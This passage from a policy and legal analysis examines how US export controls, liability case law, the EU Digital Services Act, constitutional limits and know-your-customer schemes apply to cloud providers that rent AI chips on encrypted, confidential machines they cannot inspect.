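| B300, in a GB300 rack | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The H100 figure is consistent with another Bureau of Industry and Security rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). That rule set a threshold of 21,000 TPP and named the H200, which calculates at the same speed as the H100, as a chip below it.

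The limit is 94 standard eight-GPU machines with H100s, or 41 with B200s. Forty-one B200 machines draw roughly 0.6 megawatts at full load, a tiny share of the power used by a large AI data centre. An ordinary commercial order can exceed the limit, so the rule affects more than a handful of giant customers.

The rule limits a customer's capacity, not its total amount of work. A customer may run 758 H100s all year, for a total of 6.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives a figure of 2.788 million hours for the full training run on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same calculating speed but slower links between chips. That run would have taken 758 chips about five months. The rule would slow a Chinese developer training such a model on rented chips just under the limit, but would not stop it. The limit would be a greater obstacle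 to frontier training, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

Providers also have to add up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a customer rents 150 B200s at each of three sites, each site supplies 5.4 million TPP, which is well below the limit. But if the sites are linked, the total is 16.2 million, which exceeds the limit. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing they sell to customers from the listed countries separate.

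A customer can stay under the limit by renting chips from several separate data centres. Ten unconnected data centres, owned by ten companies, could each rent it 300 B200s without exceeding the limit. Splitting the 3,000 chips this way would make them awkward to use for training, but they would still work well for inference. The rule therefore constrains large training runs more than large inference services, although BIS cites the running of advanced models, for example in cyber-espionage, as one of its reasons for the control.

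The rule also leaves unclear whose computing a provider must add together. Its background section refers to "an entity" in a listed country, while its summary refers to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, two unrelated Chinese firms could each rent 200 B200s in the same building without a licence. If it applies to all such customers together, their 400 chips come to 14.4 million TPP and need a licence. A cautious provider will add such customers' chips together until BIS clarifies the rule.

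### What counts as "knowledge"?

The licence requirement depends on knowledge, which the export regulations define broadly. Knowledge includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS may infer such awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts it had or engaged in "willful avoidance of facts". The same definition applies to the phrase "reason to know".

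Under a supplement to the regulations, a seller should look for red flags, meaning signs that a purchase is not what it seems. Examples include a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use and an order that does not fit the buyer's line of business, such as sophisticated computers for a small bakery. Without red flags, a seller may generally rely on what the customer says. If a red flag appears, the seller has to inquire, and if the answers do not resolve the concern, it should hold off on the sale or take the matter to BIS.

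In the same guidance, BIS tells firms not to "self-blind." A firm must not cut off information that reaches it in the normal course of business, for example by having its sales staff tell customers not to mention the end use or the destination. A policy of avoiding bad news will not protect a firm from liability, BIS warns, and will usually count against it.

A provider that runs only encrypted workloads is probably not self-blinding by that choice alone. It can still find out who the customer is, who owns the customer and how many chips the customer has, which is most of what it needs to apply the November rule. The provider's contracts also already forbade it to look at workloads, so their content never reached it in the normal course of business. Customers have good reasons to want encryption, and a provider that offers it to everyone is not using it to avoid a particular fact.

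The answer changes if the provider chooses not to collect information it could have collected. Suppose a new company with no visible business asks for 600 B200s on confidential machines and declines to name its parent. If the provider accepts the order because everything is encrypted, it has ignored a red flag about ownership, which has nothing to do with encryption. Or suppose engineers in Shanghai keep sending support requests on a Dutch customer's account, and a manager tells the support team to stop recording where requests come from. The manager's instruction is very close to BIS's example of the sales staff.

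Timing would also be important evidence. A provider that moves a suspicious customer onto encrypted machines a week after a journalist calls would look more like it was avoiding knowledge than one that has sold such machines for years. Moving the customer's account to a reseller at that point would look much the same.

A provider may also discover only after the transaction that it was deceived. Morrison Foerster notes that the control depends on knowledge at the time of the transaction, which seems to protect a provider that made honest inquiries. But the regulations also prohibit anyone from using or servicing an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. A provider that learns the customer or a reseller broke the rule therefore cannot simply keep the machines running until the contract ends.

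BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came with new, more specific red-flag guidance for companies involved with AI, including cloud providers whose customers train large models, according to the National Law Review. BIS never enforced the rule and has now rescinded most of it. The general guidance dates from the 1990s and was written for shipments of goods, so a provider has to work out for itself which signs are suspicious in a buyer of computing.

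### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted one type of workload from the licence requirement, namely "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers and social media companies. These systems predict what a person is likely to want and rank products, videos or posts accordingly. BIS exempted them because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is commercially valuable because Chinese retail and video apps serve customers around the world and need computing power near them.

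This exemption makes the content of a workload legally relevant. For example, a European subsidiary of a Chinese retailer might rent 400 B200s (14.4 million TPP) on confidential machines. The provider knows the customer's ultimate parent and the number of chips, which together mean that a licence is required. Whether the exemption removes that requirement depends on what the customer runs on the chips, which the provider cannot see.

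A provider may not be able to tell from outside signs whether a customer is training a recommender or a language model, because the two increasingly resemble each other. Researchers at Meta described in 2024 a recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters whose design borrows heavily from that of language models. A likely customer may also build both. ByteDance, for instance, runs one of the world's largest recommenders for TikTok and also develops frontier language models. It could rent a cluster in good faith for its recommender, then switch to training a language model because that had become more urgent. That switch would require a licence, but a provider that cannot see the workload would not notice it.

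The rule's summary gives examples of exempt businesses and a reason for exempting them, but no certificate, test or measurement for proving that a workload qualifies. One possible model is the certification BIS requires for some other chip exports. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case for certain chips, including equivalents of the H200, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, exporters must certify, among other things, the identity of their customers' remote end users in listed countries of concern (Mayer Brown, 2026). A provider could similarly ask its customer to sign a statement that the chips will run only a recommender and promise to report any change.

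Such a statement has some legal value, because the guidance lets a seller rely on a customer's word when there are no red flags. But it is weak evidence, because a customer that intends to train a language model will sign it too, and the provider will never read anything afterwards that contradicts it. The self-blinding problem is also more serious here than elsewhere in the rule. The type of workload now determines whether a licence is necessary, so a provider that chose to sell this customer a service that hides it will find it harder to argue that its ignorance was incidental.

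A provider has safer choices than relying on the signature alone. It can apply for a licence and let BIS decide. It can limit the customer to 333 B200s, provided that no other customer's chips count towards the same total. It can offer the exemption only on ordinary machines, under a contract that permits inspection. Or it can keep the machines confidential but allow them to run only software that it has examined in advance, which would probably be workable for a mature recommender. Each option requires the customer to spend more money, wait longer or give up some secrecy. That seems reasonable for an exemption that nobody can otherwise check, and BIS could use the comment period to specify which options it will accept.

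### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering a firmer legal basis for controls on remote computing. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that gives BIS its powers. BIS could then control remote access to chips as well as their movement. It would no longer need to find an export or a transfer abroad before acting, so it could cover data centres in the United States as easily as those overseas. A statute would also last longer than a rule, which the next administration can abandon, as the current one abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within four months.

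For providers that cannot see their customers' workloads, the most important part of the House text is its reference to "reckless, or negligent" access. A company is reckless if it recognises a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. This is close to the present standard, under which BIS can infer knowledge from conscious disregard of facts. Negligence would be a much larger change, because a company can be negligent without suspecting anything if it takes less care than a reasonable company would have taken.

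Suppose a provider sells 1,000 B200 chips to a reseller with a clean record and never asks who the reseller's customers are. A Chinese developer turns out to be using 500 of the chips. Under the knowledge standard, BIS would have to show that the provider was aware of a high probability of this or had avoided finding out, which would be difficult without red flags. Under a negligence standard, BIS could argue that a careful provider would have asked, and cite its own requirement of robust due diligence as proof.

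Under a negligence standard, selling encrypted computing would probably not be wrongful in itself, since the major cloud companies all offer it and it protects customers against real threats. But a court or regulator would judge the provider's precautions as a whole. The less a provider can see after a sale, the more a reasonable provider would check beforehand, so a business that combined encrypted machines, resale and superficial vetting would risk liability that it may not face today.

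The Senate text is narrower, and the House wording may not survive. On 12 November, a week before the new rule took effect, Patel and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the Act or something similar was likely to move forward. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as upcoming legislation.

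## Is a provider liable for what it cannot see, and can it be made to look?

Export law covers only some of the harm a customer can do. If someone uses rented chips to defraud pensioners or break into a hospital's records, the victims may want to sue the compute provider as well as the customer, because the provider is easier to find and has more money. In the United States, whether the provider is liable usually depends on what it knew or intended. The leading Supreme Court rulings concern deep fryers, social networks and music downloads. They are settled law on their own facts, but how they apply to rented AI chips has to be inferred.

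When liability depends on knowledge, a provider can reduce its legal risk by not inspecting workloads. A provider that inspects a sample and finds fraud must shut it down or risk liability, while one that never looks can truthfully say it did not know. Legislators can avoid this result by imposing liability regardless of knowledge, as US sanctions law largely does, or by holding providers responsible for what a careful company would have found out. Courts can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the narrower doctrine of wilful blindness.

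### The copied deep fryer

The current US test comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check its product against existing patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion, and Pentalpha began supplying the fryers to the American company Sunbeam. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and others to infringe.

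The Court held that inducing infringement requires knowledge that the acts infringe a patent, and that wilful blindness satisfies this requirement. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought SEB's design valuable enough to copy. The Court could see no reason for not telling the lawyer that it had copied the design except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

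The Supreme Court rejected the lower court's easier test, "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. Wilful blindness therefore requires more than recklessness or negligence, the two standards in the House's Remote Access Security Act.

A provider that sells encrypted machines to everyone is probably not wilfully blind. It surely believes that some of its thousands of customers are criminals, but that belief is not about any particular customer. For much the same reason, it is probably not self-blinding under export law.

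But suppose the provider's abuse desk receives nine complaints, with network logs attached, that one account's machines are attacking a chain of hospitals. If a manager tells staff to delete complaints about confidential machines without reading them, a jury could easily find that the manager believed the complaints and took a deliberate step to avoid confirming them. If the provider instead asked an outside lawyer to approve the account and left the complaints out of the file, it would repeat Pentalpha's mistake almost exactly.

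Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, thought that wilful blindness was not knowledge, and that its blameworthiness might depend on a person's reasons for staying blind. He also objected that the majority appeared to endorse the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge. If he was right, the decision matters well beyond patent law, including to a provider whose customer commits fraud.

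### The nightclub attack and the gun makers

In 2017 an ISIS member killed Nawras Alassaf at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. His family sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a US statute that lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family argued that ISIS had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it.

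The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in Twitter v. Taamneh in May 2023. It defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the justices did not want ordinary merchants to be liable for every misuse of their goods, however remote. They were also "leery" of imposing liability for a mere failure to act. The family had to connect the companies to the attack itself, so showing that they gave ISIS general help was not enough.

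This protects a compute provider well. Renting machines to everyone on the same terms looks like ordinary commerce, and failing to detect a criminal customer seems to be a failure to act rather than assistance. If a platform that could read its users' posts was not an accomplice, a provider that cannot read anything has an even better defence.

The protection is probably weaker for large customers. Transnational Litigation Blog notes that an appeal court allowed a similar claim against a Lebanese bank in 2021, and that courts might still treat banks differently because they know more about their customers. A person who opens a cloud account with a credit card is much like a social media user, but a company that rents 2,000 chips has a negotiated contract, an account manager and perhaps the provider's engineers on call. If those engineers help to tune a system they know will run a fraud, encryption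 won't protect the provider, because it has knowingly and actively assisted.

US law also makes it a crime to give "material support" to terrorist organisations, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that this covers even support for peaceful and lawful activities. A provider that knowingly rents chips to a banned group therefore could not defend itself by showing that it never saw the workload, or perhaps even that the workload was harmless.

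The Court applied Taamneh to a supply chain in June 2025. Mexico had sued seven US gun manufacturers and a distributor, arguing that they kept supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. According to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, Mexico lost unanimously because it had not identified specific criminal sales or given any reason to believe that manufacturers "attend to the conduct of individual gun dealers, two levels down".

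By analogy, a victim suing a cloud company over a reseller's customer would have to show that the cloud company was attentive to that reseller's dealings. An inattentive company is therefore harder to sue, at least as an accomplice. The doctrine of wilful blindness is supposed to remove the legal advantage of ignorance, but the ruling leaves much of it in place, because a company can stay inattentive without ever forming a belief about anyone.

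### Cox v. Sony

On 25 March 2026 the Court decided a case in which the defendant knew much more. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) reports that some subscribers of Cox Communications, an internet provider, downloaded music illegally. Copyright owners repeatedly sent Cox notices identifying the subscribers' accounts, and Cox kept many of them connected. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion.

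All nine justices voted to reverse the verdict. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a company contributes to someone else's infringement only if it intends the infringement. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement, so continuing to serve a known infringer is not enough. Inducement means that the provider "actively encourages infringement through specific acts" (opinion quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

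Encrypted computing is not tailored to infringement, since hospitals and banks use it to protect their records. Inducement depends on the provider's conduct, particularly its advertising. "Your data stay private, even from us" is a normal sales pitch. But a provider that advertised on a software piracy forum that no copyright owner could ever inspect its machines would run a real risk of liability.

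Cox also makes a provider that knows about a customer's copyright infringement nearly as safe from liability as one that doesn't, so it has little legal reason to avoid finding out. Unfortunately, it also has little legal reason to act on what it learns. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but raised a similar concern about a 1998 statute that shields internet companies from copyright claims if, among other things, they adopt a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. She argued that companies that no longer face a realistic threat of liability have no reason to meet the statute's conditions.

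Another copyright doctrine, vicarious liability, does not require a company to know about the infringement. It applies if the company profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. An appeals court cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case.

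Compute providers usually charge by the chip-hour, so they earn more the longer a customer trains a model on pirated books. A copyright owner would argue that the provider profits directly from the infringement. The provider would answer that it charges the same rate for lawful work and cannot supervise a program it cannot read. No court has settled the question. The provider's answer seems fair if it sells confidential machines to anyone, but it is much weaker if the provider could inspect the workload and has only promised not to.

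Cox is a copyright case, and courts may not apply its intent test in other fields. It does not change the "knowledge" standard in export law or help a provider that serves a sanctioned company.

### The European approach

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) exempts intermediaries from liability for information their customers provide, on conditions that vary by type of service.

A mere conduit, such as an internet access company, carries information from one place to another. It is exempt from liability if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the contents. The exemption applies whether or not the conduit knows what it is carrying, although a court can still order it to stop an infringement.

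A host stores information for its customers, and its exemption from liability depends on what it knows. It must not actually know of illegal activity or content. If someone claims damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the material or disable access to it. A host that fails these conditions loses the exemption, but whether it owes anyone money depends on other law.

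Every host must also let people report illegal content, through a system known as notice and action. A proper notice explains why the material is illegal and where it is. Such a notice gives the host knowledge of that specific item if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. General awareness that criminals use the service does not count as knowledge.

Article 8 forbids a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". Courts and authorities can still make orders in specific cases. But under the Act, an order to hand over information about a particular user can cover only what the provider has already collected to run its service, so a provider that cannot see its customers' workloads would not have to start collecting more.

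#### Is rented compute a form of hosting?

The Act's introductory recitals list cloud computing as an example of hosting. That fits storing customers' files, but it fits less well when a customer rents bare chips only to run calculations and keeps its files elsewhere. A court would probably still call the provider a host in that case, because the customer's program and model sit in the provider's memory at the customer's request. The provider is not a mere conduit, since its machines transform the data they receive.

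If renting out compute counts as hosting, a provider in Europe has a stronger claim to the liability exemption for hosts when it cannot read its customers' data. The exemption is meant for neutral companies, which take no active role that would give them knowledge of the content or control over it, and a provider that cannot read the data is about as neutral as possible.

The exemption covers only liability for information, which matters for AI. A provider that breaks sanctions by renting chips to a listed company has itself acted unlawfully, whatever data the company loads. It is unclear whether a prohibited training run is "illegal content". The Act's definition includes information that is unlawful in relation to an activity, which might cover a model in training, but its drafters were mainly thinking of material such as hate speech, counterfeit goods and images of abuse.

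#### What a notice can achieve

Suppose a fraud charity reports to the cloud company in the earlier example that a chatbot at a certain internet address is impersonating a bank's staff, and attaches recordings. The chatbot runs on a confidential machine, so the company can't inspect the program. But it can confirm that the address is its own, open the chatbot like any member of the public and hear it ask for a password. The notice would probably still give the company knowledge.

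Acting on that knowledge is harder, because the cloud company cannot delete one program and leave the rest. It would have to block the address or shut down the whole machine, which might also take down other people's lawful services. Under the recitals, complaints should generally go to the intermediary technically able to remove the specific item, which here is the model-hosting firm. They should go to the cloud company mainly when that firm refuses to act or is itself the culprit.

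A notice is far less effective when it concerns something that never leaves the machine. If a publisher writes that a customer is training a model on stolen books, the cloud company cannot confirm or refute it. The publisher could be right, mistaken, or acting for a competitor that wants to interrupt the training. An unsupported accusation would probably not give the company knowledge, though the company could sensibly forward the notice and ask the customer for an answer. A notice helps most when the evidence comes from outside the encrypted machine. If the publisher attached an internal email in which the customer admitted everything, for example, the company would know enough without seeing any files.

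### Lu's case against compelled visibility

A government might order providers to inspect customers' workloads instead of waiting for notices. In *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) argues that the US Constitution seriously restricts such orders, because the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and the First protects speech.

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a provider may search its own machines for its own reasons. The amendment can apply, however, if the government makes the provider search. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look, and several appeals courts have held that a company scanning voluntarily is not acting for the government. Google, for example, compared the digital fingerprints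 of files with those of known images, though no statute required it to.

By the same reasoning, a law requiring cloud companies to report suspicious training runs they already knew about would be fairly safe from constitutional challenge. But requiring them to search customers' workloads for such runs could turn them into government agents, whose searches would be subject to the Fourth Amendment.

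The obstacle arises only if customers have a "reasonable expectation of privacy" in the data. Lu thinks they do when they encrypt it, and compares encryption to a locked briefcase. She expects less protection for records of how much computing someone bought, because under the third-party doctrine people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a company. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that a caller had no such protection for the numbers he dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business, but it distinguished those numbers from the contents of his calls.

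Customers might also consent to searches by accepting a provider's terms, but Lu finds the courts divided on this. One federal court held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage had consented to a scan by agreeing to its terms, while an appeal court held that an internet provider's right of access did not override a customer's privacy in his email. Reserving a right to inspect on suspicion is sensible, but it may therefore weaken customers' constitutional protection in some courts.

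Lu's speech argument starts from rules about compelled disclosure. A government may usually require a business to disclose facts that are plain, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to supply. The number of chip-hours a customer used is such a fact. A rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required reports on foreign customers' models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Whether a model could do so is a matter of judgement, and she thinks courts would examine a demand for such an opinion more strictly.

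She goes further where a provider would have to write software to decrypt its customers' data. Courts have recognised that code can be speech. She argues that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy, so making the provider build a back door would force it to adopt a message it rejects. If courts accepted this, a requirement to build a broad back door would probably fail, since it would expose everyone's data in order to find a few dangerous models.

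### How well does the argument hold up?

The strongest reply is that a government can learn a lot from the provider's own business records, which include customer names, payments and chip-hours. In 1974 the Supreme Court rejected banks' objections to a law that made them keep records and report large transactions, and a duty to report very large rentals of computing power would look similar. Lu accepts most of this and recommends such reports, so her argument doesn't rule out the kind of record keeping that Heim and colleagues proposed.

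A ruling since her article has made the line between records and content less secure. In Chatrie v. United States, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026, police had obtained two hours of phone location data from Google to find a bank robber. The government relied on the third-party doctrine and lost. Justice Kagan wrote that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in records of their phone's location (quoted in WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026), and that they do not give it up "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

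Chatrie is about a person's movements, which are more intimate than a company's chip-hours, and renting 800 AI chips is not an ordinary part of daily life. Courts will probably continue to let investigators obtain basic usage records without a warrant. Second-by-second readings of power and network traffic are a closer question if investigators can use them to work out what a program is doing. In 2001 the Court held that police needed a warrant for a loosely similar technique, pointing a heat sensor at a house. But that ruling depended heavily on the special status of the home, and a provider would be measuring its own electricity.

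| What the government wants | Settled US law | Inference for AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payments, chip-hours | Weak protection for ordinary business records | A subpoena is probably enough |
| Detailed power and network readings | Strong protection against heat sensing of a home, but no rule for data centres | Probably ordinary business records, with more doubt as they reveal more |
| Readable data on an ordinary machine | Warrant needed for a phone's contents, and for email in some courts | A warrant is probably necessary |
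| Data on a confidential machine | No Supreme Court ruling on whether encryption itself creates protection | A warrant is probably necessary, and may yield only ciphertext |

The provider has rights of its own, even where the customer's protection is weak. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A rule on compute records would need a similar safeguard.

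On encrypted content, Lu's main opponent is the law professor Orin Kerr, who argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. In Kerr's view, decrypting a message is like translating a letter from a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never prohibited. Lu cites the reply that anyone can learn a language, whereas a key is meant to keep everyone else out. That reply seems right for confidential computing, which customers buy to keep the machine's owner out. Kerr also assumes that the government already holds the encrypted data lawfully, but a provider ordered to search its customers' machines would first have to obtain it.

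Even if customers won the privacy argument, the government could still get their data with a warrant. Foreign customers may not have even that protection, since the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a US search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. For a Chinese company renting chips in Finland, European law would probably matter more than the US Constitution.

The speech argument is weaker. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and several scholars think a back door is functional. Lu answers that encryption does both, because it embodies the promises that providers make in public. But a carmaker would not gain a right to refuse speed limiters by advertising its cars as the fastest on the road. If a marketing promise could turn engineering into protected speech, companies could avoid many product rules.

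Under both arguments, a government could also take the simpler step of restricting the sale of confidential machines. Requiring certain checks before large customers may rent them would not involve searching anyone's data or forcing anyone to write a decryption tool. This might be bad policy because it would weaken security for honest customers, but neither of Lu's constitutional objections obviously applies to it.

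### Should encrypted machines have a way in?

The dispute over access to encrypted data is much older than AI compute. In the best-known case, the FBI had the locked iPhone of an attacker in a 2015 mass shooting in California. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would bypass the phone's security features, and Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order. The FBI then got into the phone by other means, so the court never decided whether the order would have violated Apple's freedom of speech.

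Law enforcement officials argue that a judge has often already issued a warrant for the search that encryption blocks. In their view, a company should not be able to design its systems so that no court can obtain evidence from them. They also point out that an order can be narrow, as the government said of the Apple order, which concerned one phone in one investigation.

Security engineers answer that access is rarely that narrow. Software that opens one phone can usually open others, and anyone who steals it can use it too. This has happened with telephone networks. In 2004 and 2005 intruders used the built-in wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred others. In 2024 US authorities disclosed that hackers linked to China had copied phone company data that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

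With confidential computing, the order would have to go to the chipmaker, because the cloud provider does not hold the keys and cannot add a back door to the chip. A company such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA would have to approve altered low-level software that let an outsider read protected memory to look for misuse of AI, much as Apple would have had to approve altered software for the iPhone. Anyone who stole that software might then be able to open every machine with the same kind of chip, including machines that hold patients' records or the weights of advanced AI models.

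Lu adds that determined criminals would evade a back door by encrypting their own data. This argument is good for storage but weaker for computing, because a chip can work at normal speed only on readable data. A criminal who no longer trusted the protected environment could switch to fully homomorphic encryption, but that is still too slow for most AI work. Many would instead move to their own hardware, so the evasion argument still partly holds.

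The case against a universal back door is therefore strong, even though evasion would be harder than Lu suggests. An order aimed at one suspect is easier to defend. A court could order a model-hosting firm to record one user's future requests if the firm wrote the software inside its protected environment and can change it. A court could also authorise investigators to physically attack a single machine, since researchers have broken such protection in the laboratory. That would be slow and might fail, and its cost would discourage governments from doing it on a large scale.

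The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone companies to build their networks so that police with proper authority can intercept calls. It does not require the companies to decrypt a customer's communications unless they supplied the encryption and hold the information needed to undo it. The Act does not govern rented AI chips, but a similar rule for them would not require providers to decrypt workloads protected by confidential computing, because the provider supplies the machine but never has the key.

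## How much does customer vetting achieve?

A provider can check who its customers are without decrypting anything. It does most of the checking before the rental starts, using company registers, payment details and the applicant's own answers, so vetting avoids most of the technical and constitutional problems of inspecting workloads. This vetting is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC, a term from banking.

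### From application to refusal

Two US proposals supply most of the detail. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, designed a scheme for customers who buy enough computing to train the most capable models. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) is a draft rule for foreign cloud customers of any size. Put together, they give roughly this procedure:

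1. Identify the customer. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and compares them with government registers.
2. Trace the owners. The provider works up through each layer of ownership until it reaches people. Both proposals look for anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it.
3. Screen the names. The provider compares the customer, its owners and its directors with sanctions lists and with the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US technology.
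4. Record the purpose. The customer says in general terms what it will do with the chips and whether it will sublet them.
5. Set a risk tier. Money from an unexplained source, or an order larger than any current model needs, puts the customer in a higher tier, where the provider asks for more evidence.
6. Check again. A new owner, a bigger order or usage that doesn't fit the stated purpose reopens the file.
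7. Refuse or report. The provider turns away customers it cannot identify or may not serve, and tells the government about those who match a high-risk profile.

Encryption doesn't affect the first three steps. In the fourth, the provider can record the customer's statement but cannot compare it with the program, as Egan and Heim concede. The provider can still set a risk tier, though partly from a statement that nobody can test. A later check will catch a new owner or a doubled order, but probably not a customer who loads a different program onto the same chips. The provider can still refuse a customer for reasons other than the workload.

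The second and third steps are harder than they look because different rules concern different owners. The 25% test applies to individuals, while the November 2026 export rule depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. A subsidiary of a widely held company in Shenzhen may have no individual owner above 25%. A provider that copied the banks' form could record a chief executive's name but miss the location of the parent's headquarters, which determines whether the provider needs a licence.

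Lists have a similar weakness, since a listed company's subsidiary may have an unrelated name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies, but soon suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

### Egan and Heim's threshold

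Egan and Heim would require thorough checks only for customers whose total computing reached a threshold, initially about the amount developers had used to train models like GPT-4 or Claude 2. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can track each customer's total without seeing the workload. Warnings would come at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a customer who reached 100% without completing the checks would lose access.

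A common estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, an H100 performs 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour:

(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (3.56 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

A blind provider may not know how heavily a hidden workload is using the chips, so it would have to assume they are running at full speed. Real training runs are much slower, so the count would tend to trigger customer checks too early. Even so, DeepSeek's V3 run, at 2.788 million chip-hours, would have finished just short of the first warning. Egan and Heim expected training to become more efficient and wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly. V3 came out the year after their paper, which suggests the revisions would have to be frequent.

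One proposal for customer vetting predicts few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing than a frontier developer or at least as much. Orders worth tens of millions of dollars also usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. But the proposal leaves inference for later work and acknowledges that the scheme would miss smaller models that help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

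A developer could also split a project among several providers to stay under the threshold. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers split theirs into smaller ones, and Congress eventually made this a crime. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers, perhaps using private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. Providers would first want assurance that this didn't break antitrust law. Matching names would also miss a developer that used a different shell company at each provider.

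### The Commerce Department's draft rule

The draft rule began with an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty to report large training runs. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) describe the combination as an attempt to deal with hacking, Chinese access to chips and the dangers of frontier AI at once.

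The draft covered US companies that rent out processing, storage or networks, including on free trials. Before opening an account, a provider would have to obtain a foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the names of its owners. It would also have to log the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. It could check identities with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Its written procedures would have to say when it would refuse, restrict or close the account of someone it couldn't identify. Providers would have to keep these records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify their procedures to the department every year. The department could also order them to block particular foreigners, or customers from a whole country.

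The provider wouldn't have to verify an account's owners further if they were all American. It would have to take reasonable care in checking a customer's claim to be American, but the exemption would still give a foreign hacker a good reason to steal an American's identity.

Under a separate duty, a provider would have 15 days to report a transaction once it knew that a foreign customer could use the transaction to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would cover the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the chips and the customer's security practices. A provider that cannot see workloads could name the chips itself, but Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to depend on their customers for much of the sensitive information.

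Providers could avoid the identity rules by running an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. A provider that can't see workloads could spot some warning signs, such as forged documents or a victim's complaint. But the programme would also involve looking for suspicious account activity, so the exemption would better suit companies that can watch their customers.

The department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low figure is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers. Checking each new foreign account would take a manager about 20 minutes and cost $39. The department also assumed that each company would open only 100 to 1,000 such accounts a year, which seems far too low for Amazon or Microsoft.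 A provider that opened a million would spend $39 million on these checks alone unless it automated them.

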